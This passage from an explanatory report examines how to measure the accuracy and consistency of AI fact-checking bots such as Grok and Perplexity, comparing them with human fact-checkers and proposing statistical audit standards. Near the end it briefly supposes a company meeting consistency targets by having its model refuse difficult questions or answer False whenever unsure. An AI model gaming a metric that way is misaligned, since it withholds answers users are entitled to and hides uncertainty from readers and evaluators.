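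The last column shows the average squared distance from the reference score, so lower is better. Scoring a claim +1 when the reference is −1 gives a squared error of 4, while missing by a third of a point gives only 0.11. Gemini 3 Flash matched the exact label more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a larger squared error, so its misses were further off. The difference came from the acceptable claims, on which Gemini's squared error was 0.37 and Claude's was 0.16. On the unacceptable claims, Gemini did slightly better, at 0.17 against 0.20, so Claude's lower overall error doesn't make it the safer choice for a user whose main concern is being told that a false claim is true.

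Two features of the test probably made it easier. Fact-checkers publish few checks of true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had language models write corrected versions of false ones, and these made up most of the true half of the test. The researchers also had four models, including GPT-5.2, convert the fact-checkers' verdicts into scores, and dropped claims whose scores differed widely.

People read the fact-check articles for 204 claims and gave their own scores. These matched the reference on 98% of claims using three labels, but only 69% using seven. Gemini 3 Flash, which had to find its own evidence, reached 67% using seven labels on a different set of claims.

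Rothermel and colleagues found that models without search made larger errors on claims published after their training data ended. They take this as evidence that the models had memorized earlier verdicts. Models also have less information about recent events, which would raise their errors even if their training data contained no fact-checks.

Middle labels remain hard for newer models. *OpenFC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly identified under 1% of the claims labelled "Conflicting Evidence" in one three-label dataset, and 9% when it had tools. The only recent result on PolitiFact's verdicts is for a simpler task that leaves out Half True, the label most likely to cause errors. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 separated true and mostly true claims from false and mostly false ones with a macro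 F1 of 0.73. It correctly identified 91% of the false group but only 66% of the true group.

### One outlet's label as the truth

DeVerna's test counts PolitiFact's rating as correct and every other rating as an error. If PolitiFact rates a claim Half True and a model rates it Mostly True, the model gets no more credit than if it had chosen Pants on Fire. Yet the Washington Post might well have agreed with the model, and on many such claims neither label is clearly wrong. A low macro F1 could therefore come from a model that is often one step away from PolitiFact or from one that regularly rates true claims false or false claims true. A table of each model's labels against PolitiFact's ratings would distinguish the two.

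For example, even with web search and the summaries, GPT-4o matched only 64% of PolitiFact's Pants on Fire ratings, compared with at least 93% for every other label. It seems to have labeled most of the remaining Pants on Fire claims False, which counts as an error even though both labels mean the claim is untrue.

Small decisions about reference labels can also create an apparent bias. Rao and Callison-Burch had models grade texts on ordered scales and compared the grades with averaged human ratings. In one comparison, the models seemed almost half a step too harsh when the researchers rounded halves up to whole numbers, but the difference practically vanished when they rounded halves down. On all seven ordered scales they tested, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Shared errors among the models could cause this, but so could noise in the labels.

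Published labels also go out of date. *CAAFC* (2026) describes 375 cases in a fact-checking dataset where the timing of the evidence did not fit the label. Human annotators reviewed 100 of them, and the model's labels matched their majority verdicts better than the dataset's labels did. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) attributes most of the failures it examined to annotation problems, and warns that an accuracy gap of less than five percentage points may not show which system is better.

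Rothermel and colleagues drew claims from many outlets, which prevents one newsroom's habits from shaping the whole test. But each claim's score comes from one outlet's article. A tester needs independent verdicts from several fact-checkers on the same claim to tell a model's error from a reasonable difference of opinion.

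## AI fact-checking in public use

On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from Grok, the platform's chatbot. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar bot there. Users choose the posts and the questions, and the bots answer in free text, whereas in the experiments described so far, testers chose the claims, the wording and the permitted labels.

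### Two bots and human fact-checkers on the same posts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The study also compares the bots with a human baseline on the same posts, which few other studies do.

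| Comparison | Posts | Same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | All posts that both bots rated | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers | Sample of 100 | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | Sample of 100 | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | Sample of 100 | 64.0% |

The human figure is very close to the 63% from the panel in Allen and colleagues' study, and is the right one to compare with the bots' 54.5% and 57.7%.

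Grok and Perplexity gave opposite ratings, one true and the other false, on 13.6% of the posts they both rated. They differed by less on another 33.8%, so the ratings must have included at least one category between true and false.

These percentages are raw agreement, but they can be roughly corrected for chance. Of the posts users asked about in early 2026, Grok judged 40% true and 38% false and gave no clear verdict on 22%, according to *Fact-check?*. Two raters who assigned the three labels at random in those proportions would agree on 35% of posts and have a polar disagreement on 30%. If 35% is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is about 0.27 between the two bots, 0.30 between Grok and the fact-checkers, and 0.44 among the fact-checkers. The bots' rate of polar disagreement is less than half the rate expected by chance, but it is still high for people who want to know whether a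 post is true.

People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity. Supporters of the two parties may therefore get different verdicts on the same post because they ask different bots. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by the models changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

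### What 100 posts can establish

With one comparison for each of 100 posts, a result of 54.5% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true rate could be between 45% and 64%. The comparison between bots and humans can be more precise because both judged the same posts, so an unusually hard sample would lower both rates, and because comparing each reply with several fact-checkers adds information. Renault and colleagues report that both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

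The researchers also tested versions of Grok through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly to a model. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and their rate did not differ significantly from the human rate of 64.0%. That doesn't show that they were as good as a human, because a sample of 100 posts would usually miss the difference if a model's true rate were five points below the fact-checkers'. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 1,500 posts with one comparison each. Showing that two rates are practically equal requires equivalence testing, with a tolerated difference chosen in advance.

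*Fact-check?* reports that the revised version of the study, from September 2026, used 188 posts and three hired professional fact-checkers, who agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The human baseline was 4.7 points lower than in the February version, a change half as large as the 9.5-point gap between Grok and the humans in that version.

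The smaller gap weakens any claim that Grok is clearly worse than a human fact-checker. It isn't evidence that the public bot improved, because the posts differed and the new figure may describe Grok 3's API version. The human baseline is also uncertain because, as in Allen's study, it comes from only three people.

### Replies without a clear verdict

*Fact-check?* used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort Grok's free-text replies into true, false, mixed and declined. For the 24,439 posts with an answer, the model classified 20.0% of the replies as mixed and 2.1% as declined.

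Two people also sorted 100 of the replies. They chose the same category for 84%, with a kappa of 0.76. They matched on 71 of the 72 replies where both chose true or false, but on only 13 of the other 28. Claude agreed with each person on 74% of the replies, less often than they agreed with each other, mainly because it called more replies mixed.

Everyone was reading the same replies, so this disagreement was about what the replies meant, not whether the posts were true. Errors in interpreting replies would usually lower a bot's measured agreement with human fact-checkers but not the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, because fact-checkers can choose their own labels. Such errors could therefore explain part of the gap between the bots and the humans in Renault's study.

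A tempting solution is to drop the unclear replies, but this can raise agreement a great deal. For *Fact-check?*, Perplexity's model Sonar judged whether the main claim was accurate in 600 of the cases Grok had answered, 200 for each of three verdicts:

| Grok's verdict | Sonar: accurate | Sonar: inaccurate | Sonar could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 149 | 28 | 23 |
| False | 36 | 142 | 22 |
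| Mixed | 100 | 67 | 33 |

When Grok and Sonar both gave a clear verdict, they agreed in 291 of 355 cases (82%). Agreement falls to about 61% if the other cases are included, with a mixed verdict from Grok counted as matching a "could not decide" from Sonar, and each type of Grok verdict weighted by how often Grok gave it.

The same choice could explain much of the difference between this 82% and the 52.6% agreement that Renault and colleagues found between Grok and Perplexity. If their ratings had a single middle category, dropping every post that either bot placed in it would leave the 13.6% of posts on which the bots gave opposite verdicts and at most the 52.6% on which they agreed. The agreement rate could then be as high as 79%, with no change in any verdict.

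Agreement rises when unanswered posts are dropped because raters disagree on most of those posts. Suppose bot A gives a verdict on 100 posts and matches a fact-checker on 64. Bot B gives the same verdicts but declines to answer on 30 of the posts, including 12 where A matched the fact-checker. B then matches on 52 of the 70 posts it answers, or 74%. B seems much better than A, and better than a human who agreed with the same fact-checker on 64 of all 100 posts, even though A also gave every verdict that B gave.

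Excluding a bot's unclear replies can also lower its measured agreement with fact-checkers, if both usually call the same claims mixed. A mixed verdict may be the best answer to a claim that PolitiFact would rate Half True, so it shouldn't automatically count as a failure. A tester can avoid the problem by reporting three figures: the share of posts on which the bot gave a clear verdict, its agreement with humans on those posts, and its agreement with humans on all posts, counting "mixed" as a separate label. The human baseline needs the same three figures, because fact-checkers also sometimes say they can't tell.

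### Many replies under one post

Several users often ask Grok about the same post, which creates something like a repeated-run experiment. In the data for *Fact-check?*, Grok gave 30,390 answers on 24,439 posts. *Fact-check?* assigns each post its first true or false verdict, in order of the requests, and ignores any earlier mixed replies. This is a reasonable way to estimate how many doubted posts Grok rates as accurate, but it hides changes in the verdict on the same post.

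Grok more often judged posts false when they drew many requests. Its share of true verdicts was 51.4% when each post was counted once and 46.9% when each request was counted. The most-requested posts therefore aren't a random sample for measuring self-consistency, but they provide the most replies. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* describes a public tracker that could help researchers find the posts with the most English-language requests.

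DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war in June 2025 and found that Grok's verifications were sometimes inaccurate and contradicted one another. Some changes in its answers may have been reasonable because the news was still breaking. A flip rate calculated from such replies would combine the effects of random noise, differences in users' wording and new evidence. Separating these effects would require the time and full text of each exchange.

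Most users probably never notice a contradiction. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025 and found that Grok's answers typically reached only small audiences. In their data, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, but the true share is lower because their random sample misses some repeat requests.

### Why a public bot and its API version can differ

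One reason is how requests are worded. A tester can give a model the claim in neutral language and require a label from a fixed list. A user on X usually writes a few words under someone else's post, and the bot has to infer which of the post's claims the user doubts. In Bobek's data, 79.8% of requests were replies to an existing post or conversation, so the earlier posts could also influence the answer.

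Some users don't want a verdict. *Fact-check?* classified 24.4% of the requests it studied as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok only to mock the person who wrote the post. Bobek and colleagues describe Grok's public persona as deliberately humorous, and jokes can be hard to classify as true or false. The company can set this persona through instructions that a tester using the API doesn't send.

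Timing may matter even more, because Grok's public replies appeared a median of 59 seconds after the request in early 2026, often while a story was still developing. If a researcher later sends the same post to the API and the model can search the web, it may find articles that did not exist when the public bot replied. Human fact-checkers who rate old posts have the same advantage. This difference in timing could explain some of the API versions' higher agreement with the fact-checkers in Renault's study.

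Articles published after a post may include fact-checks of it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines a year of Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking outlet, and reports that some accurate replies cited professional fact-checkers. When a model agrees with fact-checkers because it repeats a published verdict, as in DeVerna's web-search test, the agreement is not evidence of the model's own judgement. *Fact-check?* found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred only to unnamed reports or searches, so researchers often can't tell what an answer relied on.

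API tests can also make a company's product look worse than it is. Full Fact used APIs in its 2026 trial of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that this did not test the typical ChatGPT experience, and that using links to social media posts in prompts, rather than the images or videos themselves, had affected the results. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a channel that most people don't use, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them.

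OpenAI makes a good point about links, because a model that can't open a post may guess what its picture shows. Google's retest is weaker evidence because the company ran it after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, when Full Fact's articles on many of the claims were already online. Two of the three Gemini models Full Fact tested were from the older 2.5 series, but the third, 3.1 Pro, belonged to Google's most recent generation and also made errors.

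To compare the public bot with the API fairly, researchers would need to send both the same post, with the same surrounding conversation and attached images, at the same moment. Repeating both requests several times would show how much of any difference is random variation. Without such a test, API results can't be used to measure the public bot's consistency, and it isn't safe to assume that the API is more or less consistent.

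### The same questions every day

Most conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders can't collect them as they can on X. For its first benchmark report in 2026, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, collecting about 1,540 answers from each. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and people scored the answers.

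Consistency was one of five criteria, along with factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. Full Fact defines it as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is reworded. The word "materially" is helpful because it means a chatbot can change its wording without losing marks. But the definition combines repeated and reworded questions, which need separate figures.

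Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and that, on some of the more sensitive topics, none repeated the core misinformation. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. That failure is noise, because no new evidence could justify it.

Other failures had little to do with noise. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. A chatbot that gives the same outdated figure for ten weeks is consistent but not timely. Several models also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If a model added the missing exceptions the next day, its answer would improve, but the difference between the two answers would still be noise if the rules had not changed.

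Daily answers can help separate noise from updates because the two produce different patterns. The table compares two invented chatbots that each answer a true-or-false question once a day for 70 days.

| Chatbot | Matches the previous day's verdict | Matches across all pairs of days |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict once, after 35 days, because the facts changed | 99% | 49% |
| Gives its modal verdict 90% of the time, at random | 82% | 82% |

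The first chatbot did what it should, but it looks far less consistent than the second if the tester compares all pairs of days. Comparing each day with the day before correctly ranks the first as more consistent. The second chatbot would change its verdict about 12 times in ten weeks, often returning to its previous answer, while an update based on evidence usually happens once and lasts. A single lasting change may also occur because a company replaced the model, so the tester has to check whether anything relevant happened that day.

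Full Fact's earlier trial provides examples of changes around a known event, the publication of a fact-check. The trial began in February 2026, and the reporters identified 39 major errors in its first five months. This is a count rather than an error rate, as it doesn't include the correct answers, but individual cases show how the causes can differ:

| Subject | Before the article | After the article | Likely explanation |
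|---|---|---|---|
| AI image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire | Grok said it was real | Grok corrected itself and cited Full Fact | New evidence |
| Commentator Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim MPs | A Gemini model said it had happened | The model corrected itself and cited Full Fact | New evidence |
| Fake photo of a Ryanair plane window | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was real | All three corrected themselves | Probably new evidence |
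| New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani | Grok attributed a false quotation to him | Grok dropped the quotation but denied that he was mayor | New evidence for the correction, noise for the new error |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok said it was real | Grok still said it was real | No change |

The first two cases are convincing because the citations connect each new answer to the new article. In the Ryanair case, three models switched to correct answers after the same event, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Grok's answers about Mamdani show why testers should compare whole answers as well as verdicts. Grok's verdict, that the British prime minister had not banned him from the country, was correct both times, so a test that recorded only the verdict would have found no change.

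One answer before an outlet publishes a fact-check and one after can't alone show why a model's answer changed. If a model says a fake image is real half the time, half of its initial errors will look corrected on the next attempt, even if nobody publishes anything. Asking several times before and after publication would show how often that happens. A tester could also repeat questions about similar claims that no outlet had checked in the meantime, and subtract the correction rate for those claims from the rate for claims with a new article.

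## Deciding what level of consistency is acceptable

A chatbot that gave the same verdict 66% of the time when a tester put a claim to it twice would be very noisy, even though PolitiFact and the Washington Post gave the same rating to only 64% of the claims in Lim's study. The outlets' disagreement partly reflects differences in their rules, in the wording of the claims and in the dates of publication. The chatbot would have received identical text both times, so none of these differences could explain a change in its verdict.

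### Matching each measure to a human baseline

An invented example shows how large a mistake it can be to use agreement between outlets as the standard for a model's agreement with itself. Suppose two outlets use a two-label scale, and each would give its usual verdict 95% of the time if it rated a claim afresh. Their usual verdicts match on 70% of claims. Their published verdicts would then match 66% of the time, but each outlet would agree with itself 90% of the time. A model that agreed with itself only 66% of the time would give its usual verdict on 78% of runs. It would depart from its usual verdict more than four times as often as either outlet, and would give five identical verdicts in a row on only 30% of claims.

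The opposite mistake is to expect two models to agree with each other as often as one model agrees with itself. Each measure needs its own human counterpart:

| Measure of the model | Human counterpart | Human figures so far |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt and saved evidence, several runs | One fact-checker rates the same documents again after a long gap | None for professionals |
| Same claim, new web search each time | One fact-checker researches the claim again from scratch | None for professionals |
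| Several wordings of one claim | One fact-checker rates the different wordings, months apart | None for professionals |
| One model against another | One outlet or fact-checker against another | 64–70% between outlets, about 63% in Allen's panel |
| A model against a human | A second human against the same human, on the same claims | 64.0% on 100 posts from X |

The missing figures matter because most claims about model noise belong in the first three rows. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that having people rate the same items again takes time and money, and that carelessness, distraction or tiredness can affect the second round. Fact-checkers who were bored during that round would lower the human baseline and make the model look better by comparison.

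Results from other tasks are mixed. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person and GPT-4o each labelled the same news articles by topic twice, without seeing their earlier labels. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for the model. This is the right kind of comparison, but it involved only one person and an easier task than fact-checking.

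People were much less consistent when they scored how subjective Estonian texts were. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored a set of texts, and their new scores agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.68) than with their own earlier scores. Some change was to be expected, because the set included texts on which they had strongly disagreed the first time. Still, we can't assume that a professional's self-consistency is close to 100%.

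### Leaving one fact-checker out

Where several fact-checkers have judged the same claims, a tester can check whether the model fits in with the group as well as its members do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set fact-checker A aside.
2. For each claim, count how many of the other fact-checkers match the model's verdict and how many match A's.
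3. Calculate the share of claims on which the model does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every fact-checker, and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

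Suppose that, on 100 claims, the model does better than A on 12, A does better on 15, and they tie on 73. The model then does at least as well as A on 85% of claims, and A does at least as well as the model on 88%. With ε at 0.2, the model wins easily. With ε at 0.1, it doesn't win, but it would if the proportions were the same on 400 claims.

The choice of ε therefore strongly affects whether a model passes. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments on ten datasets, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. The researchers recommend 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

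Calderon and colleagues justify the larger allowance for experts by the money and effort that a model saves. This makes sense for a researcher who has to label thousands of texts, but it is less convincing for a public fact-checking bot, because the company keeps the savings while the mistakes affect readers. They do list the consequences of mistakes as a factor in choosing ε, and they suggest requiring the model to beat more than half of the humans when the stakes are high.

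The procedure also treats the group's verdicts as the best available stand-in for the truth. A model gets the highest possible score by always returning the majority verdict, and it loses points when it is right and the fact-checkers are wrong. A weak model can also pass when most items have the same label. In one dataset, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency, and Mistral 7B, a weak model, passed on that measure by giving mostly top scores. Similarly, a model that nearly always answered False could pass on an archive of false claims. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the procedure that gives rare labels more weight.

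The test works only if every fact-checker judges enough of the same claims. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its software draws three human verdicts for each claim, replaces one with the model's verdict, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. It repeats this on many random samples of the claims. The model passes if the mixed panel's disagreement (1 − alpha) is reliably less than 10% above the human panel's.

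That limit is looser than it sounds, because one of the three pairs in the mixed panel is a pair of humans. If the model uses each label about as often as the humans do, it can disagree with a human 15% more often than two humans disagree with each other. For example, if human pairs agree on 64% of claims, the model would need to agree with a human on about 59%.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of which concerned fact-checking. The models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. On one dataset, which also had reliable correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a typical human, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

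The 10% limit grows with human disagreement, so the test becomes too easy when human agreement is very poor. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The professional panels in Allen's and Aslett's studies, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.42, would qualify, but most published fact-checks would not because few claims have verdicts from three outlets.

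### How many fact-checkers a model is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, calculate how many human raters it would take to match a model. This number, which they call the model's rater equivalence, shows how good the model is, which a pass or fail result doesn't. The tester holds one rater back and scores how well the model predicts that rater's verdicts. Next, the tester combines the verdicts of one, two, three or more of the remaining raters and scores how well each combination predicts the same verdicts. After repeating this with different raters held back, the tester finds the panel size whose average score equals the model's.

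In the earlier study of misinformation judgements, for example, one journalist's ratings predicted another's with a correlation of 0.65, and two journalists' ratings together did so with a correlation of 0.70. A model with a correlation of 0.68 would therefore predict a journalist's ratings about as well as 1.6 journalists would.

For predictions in the form of probabilities, Resnick and colleagues prefer this score:

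score = average of log(probability that the model gave to the rater's actual label)

A program that predicted whether people would find reports of news events credible had a rater equivalence of only 0.48. Someone could predict credibility equally well by asking one person about 48% of the events and using the overall average for the rest. The program's published precision and recall, between 50% and 75%, did not make this weakness obvious.

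The result depends on how the tester combines the human verdicts. If a panel's prediction treats one person's vote as near certainty, the panel does badly on this score and the model looks better by comparison. In a study of which of two pictures people preferred, Reddit votes matched a panel of 2.4 people when the researchers combined the human answers well, and 11.4 people when they used a cruder method.

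Rater equivalence also assumes that the raters are interchangeable, which is not true of two outlets with different rules for Half True. It further assumes that the raters' views of a claim stay the same during the test, which may not be true for breaking news.

Resnick and colleagues argue that a model should be scored by its average agreement with individual raters, because a majority vote hides how divided the raters were. If 60% of fact-checkers would call any given claim in a test False, a model that always answers False matches a random fact-checker 60% of the time. It would match the majority vote of a very large panel nearly 100% of the time.

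Human verdicts are not a substitute for the truth. If fact-checkers are right about 90% of claims, a perfect model would agree with them on 90%. But a model that is right about only 80% could agree with them just as often, if it repeated all their mistakes and added some of its own. For claims with a definite answer, such as whether Congress raised its members' salaries, Resnick and colleagues propose that testers establish that answer for at least a sample.

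### Comparing a model's runs with a group of people

High agreement within a group says little about whether another group would agree with it. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, measure both. Two groups judge the same items, and the researchers calculate kappa within each group. They then calculate a cross-kappa from pairs of verdicts with one member from each group:

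cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups / disagreement expected by chance)

normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa within group X × kappa within group Y)

The second formula adapts Spearman's correction for noise. Wong and colleagues applied both to people in three cities who labelled the emotions on faces in videos:

| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
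|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The two cities seem to disagree about awe mainly because people within each city hardly agreed. For contentment, people within each city had a fairly consistent idea of what it looks like, but the two cities' ideas had nothing in common. Similarly, a model can give nearly the same verdicts from run to run even though they have little to do with what fact-checkers would say.

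A tester can apply the method to a model by treating its runs as one group and the fact-checkers as the other. The formulas assume that members of a group are interchangeable, which is more realistic for repeated runs than for people with different standards. The square root is also only a rough correction when there are more than two labels.

### A worked audit

In a hypothetical audit that combines these comparisons, three fact-checkers each judge 400 claims as true, mixed or false, without seeing one another's verdicts. The model judges every claim five times, using the same saved web pages as the fact-checkers.

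| Comparison | Pairs per claim | Same verdict | Polar disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fact-checkers | 3 | 64% | 6% |
| Model and a fact-checker | 15 | 60% | 9% |
| Two runs of the model | 10 | 92% | 1% |

The audit has no human counterpart to the 92%, but this figure helps explain the gap between 60% and 64%. If the model gives its most common verdict on 96% of runs, removing all the noise would raise its agreement with a fact-checker only from 60% to about 61%. Most of the gap must come from stable differences in judgement, which voting over more runs would not fix.

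An auditor could misread the normalized cross-kappa here. If chance agreement is 35% in each comparison, kappa is 0.88 between runs of the model, 0.45 between fact-checkers and 0.38 between the model and a fact-checker. The normalized value is 0.61, which looks low against a maximum of 1. But a single fact-checker who was as self-consistent as the model would score only 0.71 against the group, because one person's stable opinions also differ from other people's. The model's score should therefore be compared with 0.71.

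The average gap of 4 points also hides differences between the fact-checkers, which become visible when the auditor leaves each one out in turn:

| Fact-checker left out | Agreement with the other two | Model's agreement with the same two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 59% | −7 points |
| B | 65% | 59.5% | −5.5 points |
| C | 61% | 61.5% | +0.5 points |

The model is a good replacement for C but a poor one for A. It would still probably pass the alternative annotator test with the allowance for experts. If the winner on a claim typically matches one more of the other two fact-checkers than the loser does, A's 7-point advantage means that A wins on about 14 more claims per hundred than the model, which is within the allowance of 20.

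### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gap runs from 9 points below the human rate to 1 point above it. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 9 points.

A non-inferiority test is better suited to the decision. Before looking at the results, the auditor chooses the largest acceptable shortfall, called the margin. The model passes only if the whole interval lies above that limit. A 5-point margin sets the limit at −5, and this model fails because its interval extends down to −9.

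| Gap and 95% interval | Significantly worse than humans? | Passes with a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (−9 to +1) | No | No |
| −1 (−4 to +2) | No | Yes |
| −3 (−4.5 to −1.5) | Yes | Yes |
| −10 (−14 to −6) | Yes | No |

The model in the third row is measurably less consistent than the human fact-checkers, but the difference is within the margin the auditor set in advance. With a significance test, a tester who wants to find no difference is more likely to succeed with a small study. A non-inferiority test removes this advantage because the tester needs enough data to show that the model is not worse by more than the margin.

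An equivalence test is even stricter, because it also fails a model whose agreement with humans is too high. This is useful to researchers who want to preserve the normal range of human opinion, but in fact-checking there is little reason to reject a model because it agrees with fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other.

The number of claims determines how precise an agreement rate can be. For a rate near 64%, with one comparison per claim, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / n):

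| Claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.4 points |
| 200 | ±6.7 points |
| 400 | ±4.7 points |
| 983 | ±3.0 points |

Cutting the margin of error to a third takes about nine times as many claims. Having more fact-checkers per claim also helps, but running the model more times helps much less because it doesn't add new claims. Similarly, Ayyagari used models to rank chatbots and found that the uncertainty about neighbouring places came mainly from the limited number of prompts.

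The audit was too small to reliably pass even a good model. If a model agreed with fact-checkers as often as they agreed with each other, a study with 400 claims and this much uncertainty would pass it only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 820 claims. The advice that 50 to 100 items are often enough applies to looser margins or to models that are clearly better than the humans.

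### Three standards for an acceptable result

One option is a fixed cut-off, such as Krippendorff's minimum alpha of 0.8. Everyone knows the target in advance, and a company can't make its model look good by hiring weak human raters. But the result depends on which statistic is used. The five models in Lenz's study narrowly missed 0.8 on ordinal alpha but fell far short of it on Fleiss' kappa. The professional panels would also fail by a wide margin.

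Wong and colleagues object that even the best possible annotations can fall below conventional cut-offs for agreement if the task is subjective or one label is rare. They report that agreement on whether online comments are toxic is typically between 0.2 and 0.4. They believe unrealistic cut-offs are part of the reason researchers have stopped reporting agreement.

Parity with humans avoids this problem by adjusting the target to the difficulty of the claims. It is a sensible standard if the practical alternative to the model is a person. Its weakness is that it allows for human disagreement from any cause, including carelessness. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes disagreements that come from error, ambiguity, impossible tasks, subjectivity and the annotators' identities. Disagreeing with a fact-checker over an ambiguous claim may not be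 a fault in a model, but misreading tables as often as a tired person does is a fault, and the parity standard still allows it.

A limit on inconsistency can be based on the harm it could cause readers. A change from Mostly False to False rarely matters much, while a change from False to True could lead someone to share a hoax or take a dangerous remedy. Two models can each repeat their own verdicts 92% of the time, but polar flips (changes between True and False) might make up 0.1% of repeated pairs for one and 4% for the other. Over a million repeated pairs, the first model would contradict itself 1,000 times and the second 40,000 times.

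In the invented audit, polar disagreement is 6% among fact-checkers and 9% between the model and fact-checkers. This 3-point difference accounts for three-quarters of the model's 4-point shortfall in agreement, but a standard that counted only matching labels would not detect it. A standard based on harm could require the model to have no more polar disagreement with fact-checkers than they have with each other, and could set a much lower limit on polar flips between the model's own runs.

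Verifying a low limit on polar flips takes many claims. If a tester runs each of n claims twice and sees no polar flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 claims with no flips, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Some mistakes also matter more because they are obvious. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, a hospital may face greater liability for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have found than one that only 60% would have found. A fact-checking service could likewise set a stricter limit on flips for claims on which all the fact-checkers agreed. But no limit on flips will catch a model that is always wrong, so the service would also need to test accuracy separately.

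### Whether to demand more of a model than of a person

One reason to hold AI models to a stricter standard than human fact-checkers is the number of requests they answer. Renault and colleagues counted requests to Grok and Perplexity over eight months. If 1% of those requests would have received the opposite verdict on a second attempt, almost 17,000 answers depended on luck. An error in a model's usual verdict may be even worse, because everyone who asks gets it, whereas separate fact-checkers would make partly different mistakes.

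Noise is also cheaper to reduce in a model than among human fact-checkers. A company can run a claim through the model five times and withhold the verdict if the runs disagree, but a newsroom can't afford five independent investigations of each claim.

The case for accepting human parity is that, without the model, most of the posts people ask about would realistically get no professional fact-check. The two bots received about 14 times as many requests in those eight months as there are fact-checks in the FACTors dataset, which covers three decades. A model as reliable as one fact-checker could help many of these people, and withholding it until it is much better than a human has a downside too.

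Requiring very high consistency could also encourage the wrong changes, since a company could meet the requirement by having its model refuse difficult questions or answer False whenever it is unsure. A model that always gives the same verdict on an ambiguous claim may hide uncertainty that readers should know about.

A model has no good reason to give opposite verdicts on the same claim from the same evidence, so scale and the low cost of repeated runs justify a strict limit on polar flips between runs, however consistent human fact-checkers are. Disagreement with a fact-checker can be legitimate, so human parity with a margin chosen in advance is a more reasonable standard for that measure. The margin should be smaller for health claims than for political statements near Half True, because the harm is greater and the right answer is usually clearer.

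Even if its product passes the audit, the company would need to repeat it on recent claims and after every major update. Resnick and colleagues warn that people may adapt to an automated judge, so the claims it judges after launch can differ from those in the test. For example, people who post hoaxes could learn which wording gets a favourable verdict.

### What a report of consistency should state

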